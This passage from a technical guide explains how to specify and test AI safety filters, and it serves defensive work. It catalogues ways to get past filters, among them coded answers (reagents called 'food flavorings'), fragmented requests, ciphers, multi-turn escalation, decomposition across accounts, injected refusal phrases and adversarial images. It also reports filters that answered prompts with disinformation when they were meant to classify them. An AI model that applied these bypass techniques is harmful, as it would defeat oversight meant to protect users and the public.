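A specification should limit queries and graded submissions separately, because an attacker may send hundreds of queries while developing one attack, then submit only the finished version for grading. For most of the first contest, participants could submit an attack once and retry once, but this rule did not limit the queries they used to develop it. The specification should also state how many accounts the attacker can open.

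The information an attacker gets from the filter can matter more than the number of tries. An attacker who sees the filter's score can change a few words, check whether the score fell, and keep the changes that helped. Each failed attempt is much less informative if the attacker sees only that it was blocked, although a streaming filter also reveals roughly which part of the answer triggered the block. Operators can hide scores on their own service, but anyone can download an open filter and read the scores from a private copy.

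Attackers also need to know whether an answer is any good. Sharma and colleagues told participants which answers had at least half as much detail as the undefended model's, but not their exact scores. They note that a real novice would have less help, since novices usually can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds plausible. For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues went further and gave attackers sample questions with their rubrics.

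A narrow description of the attacker is fine if the conclusions are equally narrow. Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who submits published jailbreaks, has no access to the detector and doesn't adapt to it. They report which known attacks a detector catches and leave adaptive attackers out of scope.

### A worked specification

Here is an invented specification for an exchange filter on a chemistry-tutoring service:

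The filter must block practical help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of the chemicals on the attached list. It must allow school chemistry, household chemical safety and information about common medicines. An answer is a failure if it reaches the user, scores at least half the undefended model's average on the rubric for that question, and a chemist who has not seen the filter's result considers it usable help. The chemist grades each failure as limited, substantial or complete help. An attack is high-risk if it produces failures on at least six of eight questions, and universal if it does so on all eight. The attacker has no chemistry training and is limited to $5,000, 80 hours, three accounts and 3,000 queries. The attacker can see answers and whether a query was blocked, but not scores. Testers must be at least as skilled as this attacker and work within the same limits.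 They receive a description of the safeguards and may submit each attack for grading twice.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The example meets only part of this guidance. It names the attackers and its assumptions, which is part of the first step, but it has no pass mark. The testers could set one before they start, such as no universal attacks and at most one high-risk attack. They would also need a date for the next test. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence.

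The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives more detailed advice on this in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. The draft recommends giving testers a clearly defined task, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have. It also recommends that a task standing in for a real harm should be at least as easy to achieve as the harm. The example meets this condition because getting eight answers is easier than making a weapon.

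NIST also recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and making the task easier if the testers have less. A developer might give them extra access or divide a hard task into parts. The tutoring service example includes no such adjustment. It also covers only attackers who go through the service, while NIST's draft guidance is to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the model's code and parameters. If the service used an open filter, the specification would need a second attacker who could run a copy of the filter and see its scores.

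Both documents leave the numbers to the developer, including how much detail makes an answer harmful and how long testers should keep trying. More guidance on measuring harmful help may follow, since NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a separate draft about evaluating uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives its user.

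## The kinds of attack a filter should withstand

Once testers have decided what counts as a failure and who is attacking, they need a list of attacks to try. Names are a poor basis for this list. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,521 published attacks and found one of them under 29 names. They sort attacks by the layer of defence each gets past. For a filter, it helps to ask what information it lacks but needs to judge the case correctly, such as the meaning of a word, the plain text behind a cipher, an earlier message or the other half of the exchange.

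### Specialist vocabulary

Some harmful requests can get past a filter without disguise because they use specialist jargon. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to obscure high haircuts in asset valuations may be asking for help with misrepresentation, but a filter trained on everyday conversation can easily treat the question as harmless. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ExpGuard* to explain why general-purpose filters miss harm in finance, medicine and law. Filters that read answers can miss the harm too, because the answer is likely to use the same jargon.

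A test needs harmful requests built on technical terms and harmless requests that use similar terms. Otherwise a filter could score well by flagging jargon. Choi and colleagues took terms from Wikipedia, removed unsuitable ones automatically, and kept the 2,646 that a majority of three reviewers approved. A language model wrote harmful requests around these terms and turned encyclopedia articles into harmless requests. Experts in each field then annotated a test set of 2,275 examples.

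Subject knowledge isn't always enough to label a test case. The collection labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, although according to its own explanation the practice isn't always illegal. An operator whose policy permits such questions would count blocking this one as a false alarm, so test cases taken from elsewhere need to be checked against the operator's policy.

The obvious remedy is to train the filter on cases from the field, as Choi and colleagues did. If the filter follows a written policy, the operator can also define the relevant terms in it, but this covers only the terms someone thought of.

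### Fictional, professional and persuasive framing

A framing gives a reason to comply, for example by presenting the request as coming from a novelist, a security auditor or a worried colleague. The harmful part may be easy to read. Young tried requests presented as academic research, corporate security work and routine business questions, along with older role-play jailbreaks. At least seven of the ten filters misjudged 291 of the 1,445 prompts, and most of those were role-play or research-framed requests.

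Input filters are the most exposed to requests with a false purpose, since they can rely only on the stated purpose and can't check a job title. The model's answer is better evidence, so it helps to have a filter that reads the answer and applies a policy based on what the text would enable someone to do. A fictional chemist can be convincing without giving correct quantities, and if the answer contains a procedure that would work in real life, the fictional setting doesn't make it safer.

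That doesn't work for every professional framing. If someone asks how suppliers get access to a company's database, the correct answer is the same for a supplier and an impostor, so the company's login system has to check who is asking.

Testers should present each harmful request both plainly and in several framings, and put harmless requests in the same framings. Comparing the plain and framed versions of a harmful request isolates the effect of the framing. The harmless requests show whether the filter is simply blocking fiction, or anything that mentions an audit.

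### Encodings and altered spelling

Attackers can replace letters with look-alikes, break words up with punctuation, or write the whole request in a cipher. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2025 taxonomy of jailbreaks, attributes the success of such methods to "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model can often read kinds of text that its safety training never covered.

When an encoded request gets past a filter, either the filter never recovered the harmful content or it recovered the content and still returned "safe". More training on verdicts can fix only the second problem. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a simple detector on each filter's internal signals to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it unchanged to encoded prompts. If the detector still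 worked, the content was present in those signals.

The detector seemed to work on only three of 19 encodings for one filter and four for the other after controls for prompt length and other shortcuts. Without those controls, it passed an ordinary significance test on 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. However, the harmful prompts differed in length from the harmless ones, and encoding preserved the difference, so the detector could have been measuring length. The clearest case after the controls was text interleaved with invisible characters. For about 8 of 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3, and 7 with WildGuard, the content was recoverable but the filter still passed the prompt.

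Neither filter blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts written in any genuine cipher. The method couldn't establish which problem caused these failures, so testers don't know which repair would work.

Cleaning up text before scoring it helps against simpler disguises. For *Baszta*, the Polish filter, the clean-up converts look-alike letters to standard ones and repairs odd spacing. Look-alike letters changed 5.5% of the filter's labels without the clean-up and none with it. However, the developers generated the disguises themselves, so an attacker using a different one might still succeed.

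Decoding has limits too. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Fairoze and colleagues that starts from the impossibility result that no filter much faster than the generator can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze and colleagues then beat four commercial systems and fourteen open filters with prompts that the generator could decode but the filter couldn't. Checking the output gives the operator another chance to catch the attack, if the answer is in readable form.

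A test should include harmless as well as harmful examples for every encoding. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts written in one encoding. It also blocked 44 of 100 harmless prompts that had the same surrounding instructions but no encoding, and 45 of 100 with neither. The 25 blocks are therefore poor evidence that it could decode the text.

### Less-used languages

Translation can have the same effect as a cipher. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into less-used languages raised the rate at which they bypassed one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Generators are no longer reliably more vulnerable in less-used languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English.

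The evidence of a weakness outside English is clearer for filters. *SingGuard* (2026) compares filters on parallel prompts in many languages and on real toxic prompts collected in those languages. Many scored 15 to 35 F1 points lower on the collected prompts. Qwen3Guard, in its lenient setting, fell from 84 to 52. The two sets may also differ in the harms they contain, so language probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

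Multilingual filters get much of their training data from machine translations of English. A test built the same way can have the same gaps as the filter, because translated English rarely contains local slang, insults or dialect. Testers need cases written by native speakers, including harmless ones and ones that mix languages. A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because a filter that rarely flags anything in Swahili will rarely flag harmless Swahili. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, highlights a false-alarm rate only if the filter catches at least half the harmful cases.

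Covering every language separately would take a lot of work. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters and trained a filter on 13 widely used ones from across the clusters, relying on what the filter learned to carry over to similar languages. It used machine translation for those 13, so a test in the remaining languages still needs native writing.

### Machine-optimised strings

An attacker can use a program to search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model more likely to comply. The program changes the string a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. The resulting string often looks like gibberish, though the request beside it may be readable. Iyer and colleagues group these strings with encodings because both get past input filters.

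If a program searches for an attack string by optimising only against the generator, a filter that reads the answer still receives plainly harmful text. If the program can also read the filter's score, it can look for a string that lowers that score. A test set should record which model each string was optimised against, because testing a filter with a string copied from an old paper gives only weak evidence of how it would handle an attack aimed at it.

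*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports the share of attacks that get past the input check, then the share of those that the output check catches. This is more useful than a single combined rate, which wouldn't show whether the output check contributed anything. In the same paper, one commercial moderation tool's detection rate ranged from zero to 64% across different attacks.

Combining different kinds of filter may also help, because the string then has to mislead two different calculations. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a separate classifier and a probe, a small detector that reads the generator's internal signals. On stored jailbreak attempts, the pair outperformed either one alone, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Those attempts came from people, so the benefit against machine-optimised strings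 needs to be tested separately.

### Gradual escalation over several turns

A conversation can reach a harmful request through a series of small steps. The last message might just ask for more detail on the third point, and whether that request is harmful depends on what the third point was. A filter that scores each message alone doesn't have that information. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers are designed for single turns and can't use the conversation history.

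A filter that receives the whole conversation may still use it poorly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared two filters that accept whole conversations. On human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 and the smallest Llama Guard 3 had 0.695, where 0.5 is chance. More history can even make detection worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's gradients, which training uses to adjust the model. The detector did best with only the latest turn, and its AUROC fell steadily as the window grew to seven turns, because harmless turns diluted the signal.

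*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that summarises each turn separately instead of putting the conversation into one long text. A second module then relates the turns to one another and returns to the details where necessary. The detector reached an F1 of 93.9 on 14,038 conversations, 7 points above Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-alarm rate.

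Test cases need both the user's messages and the generator's replies, with a label for each turn, because a flag that comes after the harmful answer is too late. Collections of human attacks sometimes contain only the attacker's messages, so for *Conf-Guard*, researchers had a model write the missing replies. The harmless conversations should resemble the attacks in length and topic, or a filter can score well by flagging long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* rejects one set of conversations as a main test because it has this kind of problem.

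False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Testers should report the rate per conversation, as *Conf-Guard* does.

### Harmful material in a long context

A filter can miss undisguised harmful text when it is inside a long document. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) put short labelled examples inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 filter configurations. As the total length rose from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the detection rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

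To test whether length itself reduced detection, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with repeated copies of the harmful text. Average detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Most of the loss with neutral filler therefore occurred because the harmful part made up a smaller share of the text.

Checking a document in pieces reverses some of the dilution. Chen and colleagues' method first runs the filter on the whole text. If the filter finds nothing, the method may check the text again in pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length, and blocks the text if any piece looks harmful. This raised the average F1 of six filters on the longest texts from 40 to 79.

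Checking a long document in pieces creates two new problems. An attacker can spread a request over several pieces so that none is harmful alone, and each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A 32,000-word document contains 125 pieces of 256 words, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece would become about 12% per document if the errors were independent. Testers need long harmless documents to measure the false-alarm rate per document. They also need long documents with harmful material placed together at the start, middle or end, and others with it scattered throughout.

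Filters that read a generator's internal signals can suffer from dilution too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some probes score every token and take the average. Suppose ten harmful tokens score +5 each and every other token scores −1. In a 50-token request the average is +0.2, which indicates harm, but in a 1,000-token request it is −0.94, even though the highest score is still +5.

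One of the team's designs therefore uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. Another averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a single stray score should matter less. These designs handled long inputs better, but multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained only partly solved.

### Requests split across messages and accounts

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that a filter should allow individually, then combine the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from direct harm, where a single message is enough. A filter that judges each request separately is vulnerable to this attack even if every judgment is correct, because no single request is harmful.

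When an attack is split across several requests, the test case must contain all of them, with a label for the whole task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 tasks into an average of six parts each. No single part should include both the capability and the specific details that make it harmful. To check this, the researchers gave each part alone to three filters that had no role in writing it, and people reviewed a sample of 150. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes some cases harder by alternating the parts with unrelated harmless requests, so a monitor can't rely on the parts arriving together.

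An attacker can split a task into parts without making the answers less useful. In one experiment in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weak model passed disguised parts of 12 security exercises to a stronger model. The weak model solved 64% of the exercises when it chose each part based on the previous answer, and 28% when the split was fixed. The stronger model solved 44% when it received the exercises directly. Twelve exercises is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that splitting a task slows attackers down.

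The remedy is a monitor that considers related requests together, but the service must be able to tell which requests are related. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the service can't connect, using 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities. No policy stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Better classification of each request wouldn't solve this. The service would need stronger identity checks or would have to accept more refusals.

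### When the request and the answer each look harmless

Anthropic's first filters used one classifier to check the request and a smaller one to check the answer without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past these filters.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks up a harmful request and scatters the fragments through innocent material, such as the functions in a computer program. The generator then has to reassemble the request and answer it. A harmless equivalent would be a spreadsheet of holiday plans with the words "how", "to", "bake" and "bread" in distant cells, and a note giving the order in which to read them. The input filter would receive every word of the question, but not together in a sentence.

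In an output obfuscation attack, the generator disguises its answer. Some disguises, such as standard encodings, can be decoded from the answer alone, but others require a key that appears in the request. For example, a request might tell the generator to call flour "sand" and water "glue". An output filter looking for bread recipes then receives instructions for kneading sand with glue, while the input filter receives an odd rule about names. During Anthropic's testing, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Attackers could also combine methods by splitting the request into fragments to get it past the input filter and disguising the answer to get it past the output filter.

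An exchange filter reads the request, then evaluates the answer as the generator writes it, with the whole conversation available. This helps against coded answers because the same filter sees both the key and the coded text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2026 summary of the work, explains that advice on using food flavorings is easier to recognise as harmful beside a request that uses "food flavorings" as code for reagents.

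An exchange filter helps against reconstruction, even though the input filter already had all the fragments, because the generator often reassembles them in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text often resembled the ciphers that Anthropic trains its input filters to block, so an attack that was invisible in the request became detectable once the answer began.

The exchange filter needed no special training. Anthropic used its existing type of input classifier and gave it the answer as well as the prompt. In red-teaming, attackers found fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as they did with separate filters. Some of the improvement may have come from using a stronger model rather than from the added context, because the exchange filter was larger than the output filter it replaced. The larger model also increased the compute needed to run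 the filters by about 50%, so Anthropic later added a first stage that uses less compute.

To test for these weaknesses, each case must include both the request and the answer, with a single label for the pair. Testers can have the filter score the request alone, the answer alone and then both together. If either half alone is enough for a correct verdict, the case doesn't test the filter's use of context. Testers should also pair suspicious-looking answers with innocent requests, such as a real question about food flavourings, to check that the filter isn't just blocking the code words.

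An exchange filter still fails if the key to an encoded message is outside the text it reads, for example in an earlier conversation. It also fails if the whole exchange is in a cipher that the generator can decode and the filter can't.

### Text addressed to the filter

Most recent filters are language models, so they can end up following instructions in the text they are supposed to judge, which is a form of prompt injection. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that some older kinds of software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A language model has no such boundary, and it is useful partly because it can follow unfamiliar instructions.

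A filter can also stop acting as a classifier even when nobody has addressed it directly. Young found this in two public filters. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. These percentages are approximate because they come from an automated search for long, conversational replies, with a manual check of a sample. The filters' answers included manipulation scripts and finished disinformation articles. Young's explanation is that both filters began as general chat models, and some prompts brought back that earlier behaviour.

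Young argues that this turns a defence into a source of harmful text, which is true if the application displays or forwards what the filter writes. But most applications only need the filter's verdict, so a missing verdict is the more likely problem. If the software passes everything that the filter doesn't explicitly call unsafe, a filter that writes an essay instead of a verdict lets the request through.

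Chen and colleagues found a similar failure with attacks that put many example exchanges before the harmful request. One filter, YuFeng-XGuard, copied the form of the examples, and the software couldn't interpret 88.1% of its replies. The filter caught about 11% of the attacks. When the researchers split the same prompts into pieces, it caught all of them, so it could recognise the content once the examples no longer dominated its input.

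Operators can avoid free-form replies by comparing the probabilities a filter assigns to the two possible verdicts, as Shieldstral does. This always gives a score, but the score can be meaningless, so Zhang and colleagues also check the two verdicts' combined probability. If it is far below one, the filter was about to write something else. They added this check after reading one filter's probabilities at the wrong position, which made it seem to block nothing when it actually blocked almost everything.

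An attack can also change a filter's verdict without changing the format of its reply. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which a refusal phrase in a harmful answer could make a filter label the answer safe. Testers can add such phrases, or remarks addressed to the filter, to text whose correct label they know. They should count changed verdicts separately from invalid replies because the two problems need different fixes. If a reply is invalid, the application should block the text or send it for review.

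### Images and audio

If a generator accepts images or audio, an attacker can put the request there, and a filter that reads only text will miss it. Converting images and speech to text helps when the harm is in the words, but the filter will still miss anything the transcript leaves out, such as the objects in a photograph or a speaker's tone.

The meaning of a request can depend on both its text and its image. "Can I eat this?" means something different beside a photo of an apple than beside a photo of a wild mushroom. A test should include cases where the harm is in the text alone, in the image alone, and only in the combination, with similar harmless cases for each. A strong signal in either the text or the image can determine the whole verdict, so a filter may appear to classify combinations well when it is responding only to the image. Recordings need their own cases with different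 accents and background noise, because a transcription error can remove the word that determines whether a request is harmful.

Filters such as SingGuard, which read images and text together, are the natural remedy. But attackers can also target the image input, because small changes to an image can alter the filter's verdict.

### Attacks that make a filter block harmless content

Some attackers want the filter to block harmless requests. A competitor might want a service to seem broken, while others might hope that enough false alarms will persuade the operator to switch the filter off. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes ways to trigger false alarms with text, including adversarial prompts and tampering with a safeguard's training data.

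In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) caused false alarms by making small changes to ordinary photographs so that a filter's internal representation of them resembled that of unsafe images. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online and other people innocently use them in requests. The attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, so each image has to cause a false alarm with many different questions. With the larger of two limits on the changes, the filters blocked 76% to 86% of realistic requests, depending on the filter and the source of the photographs. They blocked almost none with the original images. An attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. About 80% of images made Llama Guard 3 Vision falsely report violent crime.

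These attackers had complete access to the filter. Images made for one filter fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so an operator who keeps a filter private is much safer from this method than one who uses a public filter unchanged. Simple image processing was only partly effective; with the smaller limit on changes, compressing the images reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

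Since the images rarely transferred between filters, an operator could require a second, different filter to confirm each block. That would reduce these false alarms, but a harmful request would then need to get past only one of the two filters. Sending disagreements to a person would avoid that problem if there are few enough to review. Testers need altered harmless cases for this family of attacks, and should report the results separately from ordinary false alarms because an average over everyday traffic would hide them.

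### Misses without an attacker

Ordinary use exposes many of the same weaknesses. A person who pastes in a long report dilutes any harmful content in it as effectively as an attacker would. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 study in which less-used languages were about three times as likely as widely used ones to elicit harmful content, even when users weren't trying to get it. Dialects and mixed-language messages could cause similar misses.

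Filters have trouble with topics newer than their training data. A drug or type of fraud that appeared later may have a name the filter was never trained on. If a filter judges text against a written policy, the operator can add the new name to the policy without retraining the filter. Testers can add recent topics to the test set and compare the results with those for older topics of similar severity.

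Kramár and colleagues planned for such changes when they divided up their data. They trained their probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, but set the thresholds using only short requests. Long harmless traffic, long attacks and existing jailbreaks appeared only in the final test. That test is therefore much closer to what a filter faces after release, because it includes kinds of input that influenced neither the probes nor their thresholds.

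The table lists what the filter lacks in each case and a design that can supply it.

| Family | Information the filter lacks | Design that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist vocabulary | The technical meaning of a term | Training cases from the field; definitions in the policy |
| Fictional, professional or persuasive framing | The real purpose of the request | A filter that reads the answer and judges what it enables; identity checks |
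| Encodings and altered spelling | The plain text | Clean-up or decoding before scoring; a check on the answer |
| Less-used languages and dialects | Familiarity with how people write in them | Native-written training cases; training across related languages |
| Machine-optimised strings | A score that the string hasn't distorted | A check on the answer; filters that work in different ways |
| Gradual escalation | Earlier turns | A filter that relates the turns of a conversation |
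| Long contexts | A strong enough signal from a small harmful part | Checks on both the whole text and its pieces; highest scores instead of averages |
| Requests split across messages or accounts | The other requests in the task | A monitor that groups requests; stronger identity checks |
| Fragmented requests and coded answers | The reassembled request, or the key to the answer | An exchange filter |
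| Text addressed to the filter | A firm boundary between instructions and the text to judge | Verdict probabilities with a validity check; a block or review when the reply is invalid |
| Images and audio | Content outside the text, or its connection with the text | A filter that reads every medium the generator accepts |
| Attacks that cause false alarms | Independent evidence that the content is harmless | A second, different filter, with review of disagreements |
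| New topics | Facts that appeared after training | An updated policy and recent training cases |

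## Building a test set with broad coverage

Two people who agree that a test set has good coverage may disagree about what it contains, because the word has at least three meanings:

- Presence: the set contains every relevant kind of case.
- Proportion: each kind makes up the same share of the set as it does of real use.
- Difficulty: the cases within each kind are as hard as an able attacker would make them.

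*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes a sample that includes every kind of item, like Noah's Ark, from one that keeps the population's proportions, like a miniature. It also warns that averages from the first kind of sample will differ from the population's averages.

Consider an invented service where 90% of harmful attempts are plain requests, 8% are role-play and 2% are encoded. Its filter misses 1% of ordinary plain attempts, 10% of ordinary role-play and 40% of ordinary encoded text. Three test sets give very different results for this one filter:

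| Test set | Presence | Proportion | Difficulty | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary attempts of each kind | Yes | No | No | 17% |
| 1,000 ordinary attempts in the same mix as real use | Yes | Yes | No | 2.5% |
| 300 role-play attacks that a specialist spent weeks refining | No | No | Yes, for role-play | 60% |

Proportion doesn't guarantee presence either. A random sample of 30 attempts from this service has about a 55% chance of containing no encoded text.

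When testers measure missed attacks, the worst case counts, so what matters most is which kinds of attack the test set includes and how difficult they are. The proportion of each kind of example matters most for measuring ordinary false alarms, because testers are interested in the average rate.

Cases can also be so hard that good and bad filters both fail them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much testers learn when an attack fails. If an attack has a 90% chance of beating a risky system and a 10% chance of beating a safe one, one failed attack is good evidence of safety. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed attacks in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one in the first case. Attacks that beat nearly every filter still show what an attacker can do, but they are a poor basis for comparing filters.

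### From dimensions to cases

Testers start by listing the dimensions along which cases differ, usually harm topic, attack family, language, length and number of turns. Topic and attack family need separate dimensions because almost any disguise can hide almost any topic. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep them separate in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They chose 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of 11 harm topics, and disguised them using 12 known attacks. They also sent the plain prompts to each model to measure how much the attacks changed the results.

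The values along each dimension should come from the filter's policy and the people who use the service. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard benchmarks in English. It uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a benchmark's authors had in mind and the population a system serves. A company with customers in Kenya could fill every cell of such a benchmark's grid without testing the filter in Swahili.

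Crossing the dimensions produces a grid with one cell for each combination of values. Some combinations can't exist, such as gradual escalation in a single message. Testers should mark these cells as impossible so that nobody mistakes them for gaps in coverage.

To fill a cell, testers collect or write harmful requests, apply the disguise and, for an exchange filter, record a generator's answers. Someone then has to check the labels, because a translation may have lost the harmful meaning, or the generator may have failed to decode a cipher and written nonsense, which the filter should pass. Maple and colleagues had people check that the chosen prompts could be turned into attacks before using them.

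To make a cell difficult, testers can include attacks that beat other filters. They should avoid picking cases because the filter under test missed them, since that would push its measured miss rate towards 100% however good the filter is.

Near-duplicates make a cell look fuller than it is. Thirty rewordings of one role-play story are closer to one case than to thirty, because a filter that recognises the story will probably catch them all. Software can find near-duplicates by comparing wording and meaning, and a person can then group the cases that share a template. Cases should be compared only within a cell, because the same request appears in other cells on purpose, in a different disguise or language.

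*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar rule into an automated search for attacks. A search that finds many variants of one jailbreak fails the paper's requirements for diversity and coverage, however many of them succeed. But the paper defines coverage as the share of threat categories in which at least one attack succeeded. This definition suits a search for weaknesses but not a test set, because a test set would have zero coverage if the filter caught every attack. A test set's coverage should count valid cases, whether or not the filter catches them.

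Each harmful cell also needs harmless cases with the same topic, disguise, language and length. This roughly doubles the number of prompts to write, but it is worthwhile. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight models from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts. These models may have been robust to the attacks, or they may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Harmless requests in the same disguises would help to separate these explanations.

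Finally, testers should publish the number of cases in every cell, including the empty ones, because empty cells can greatly change the average miss rate. If 34 of 336 cells are empty and the average miss rate over the rest is 2%, the average over the whole grid could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.9%. Maple and colleagues left out one of their 12 attacks because of a problem with the automated judging, and they state that their results cover 11.

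### Every combination or every pair

For example, testers of a text-only service might cover eight harm topics, three languages, two context lengths and seven attack families: specialist vocabulary, false framing, encodings, machine-optimised strings, gradual escalation, fragmented or coded exchanges, and text addressed to the filter. Language and context length are kept separate from the attack families so that testers can combine a less-used language or a long context with any family.

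The full grid has 8 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 336 combinations. With 30 harmful cases per combination, the test set needs 10,080 cases. The number per combination depends on how precise the results must be.

A pairwise design is smaller because it includes every pair of values from different dimensions at least once, but not every combination of three or four values. There are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of topic and family, so the design needs at least 56 combinations. Exactly 56 are enough if the language and length for each pair depend on the sum of its topic number (1 to 8) and family number (1 to 7). The remainder when the sum is divided by 3 determines the language, and whether the sum is odd or even determines the length. With the same total of 10,080 cases, each combination gets 180.

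The design now tests each topic with a given family in only one language and at one length, leaving 280 of the 336 combinations without cases. Suppose the filter catches encoded requests about fraud in English and Spanish but misses them in Swahili. If the design pairs encoding and fraud in English, the filter may handle all 180 cases correctly. If a weakness depends on one topic, family and language, the design has a one-in-three chance of including that combination, or one in six if the weakness also depends on length.

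For the same total number of cases, the full grid is usually a better choice than the pairwise design, unless each new combination takes a lot of work to set up or testers need a precise miss rate for particular combinations. Both designs have 180 cases for each pair of topic and family, but the full grid spreads them over six combinations of language and length. The pairwise design is most useful for reducing the number of cases, since 56 combinations at 30 cases each need only 1,680. As a compromise, testers can use 168 combinations to include every set of three values, with 60 cases per combination if they keep the original total.

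Pairwise testing comes from software engineering, where it catches many bugs but can miss others. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in NIST's guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give an example in which 10 tests cover every pair of settings among 72 possible computer configurations. In one NASA application, 67% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance. For a four-dimensional grid with 336 combinations, that means testing all of them.

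Those percentages may not carry over to safety filters. A software fault often appears only when a few exact conditions hold, while a filter's miss rate can rise gradually as a request becomes longer or less familiar. Attackers also look for combinations that ordinary users seldom produce. Pairwise testing is a reasonable way to find where a filter is generally weak, but it can't establish the worst case. Testers can use it first, then test every language and length for the topics and attack families with the highest miss rates.

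The savings grow with more dimensions. Adding a choice between single-turn and multi-turn attacks would double the full grid to 672 combinations before removing impossible ones, but 56 would still be enough to cover every pair of values.

### What the public benchmarks cover

Few teams write a whole test set themselves, so the contents of public ones matter. In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues published an audit based on 932 papers from 2023 to 2026. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, then merged different names for the same attack to get 2,521 attack groups. They sorted these groups into a list of 507 attack types, including 106 they added themselves that no paper in the collection mentioned.

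They then placed the attack types in a grid of 24 cells, with four attacker aims and six techniques. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and shows which cells each of three main benchmarks covers. H stands for HarmBench, a set of jailbreak tests. I and A stand for InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents (models that can use tools). An asterisk marks partial coverage.

| Attacker's aim | Override instructions | Persuade or deceive | Disguise text | Use other media | Plant instructions in outside data | Exploit model internals |
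|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Extract private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

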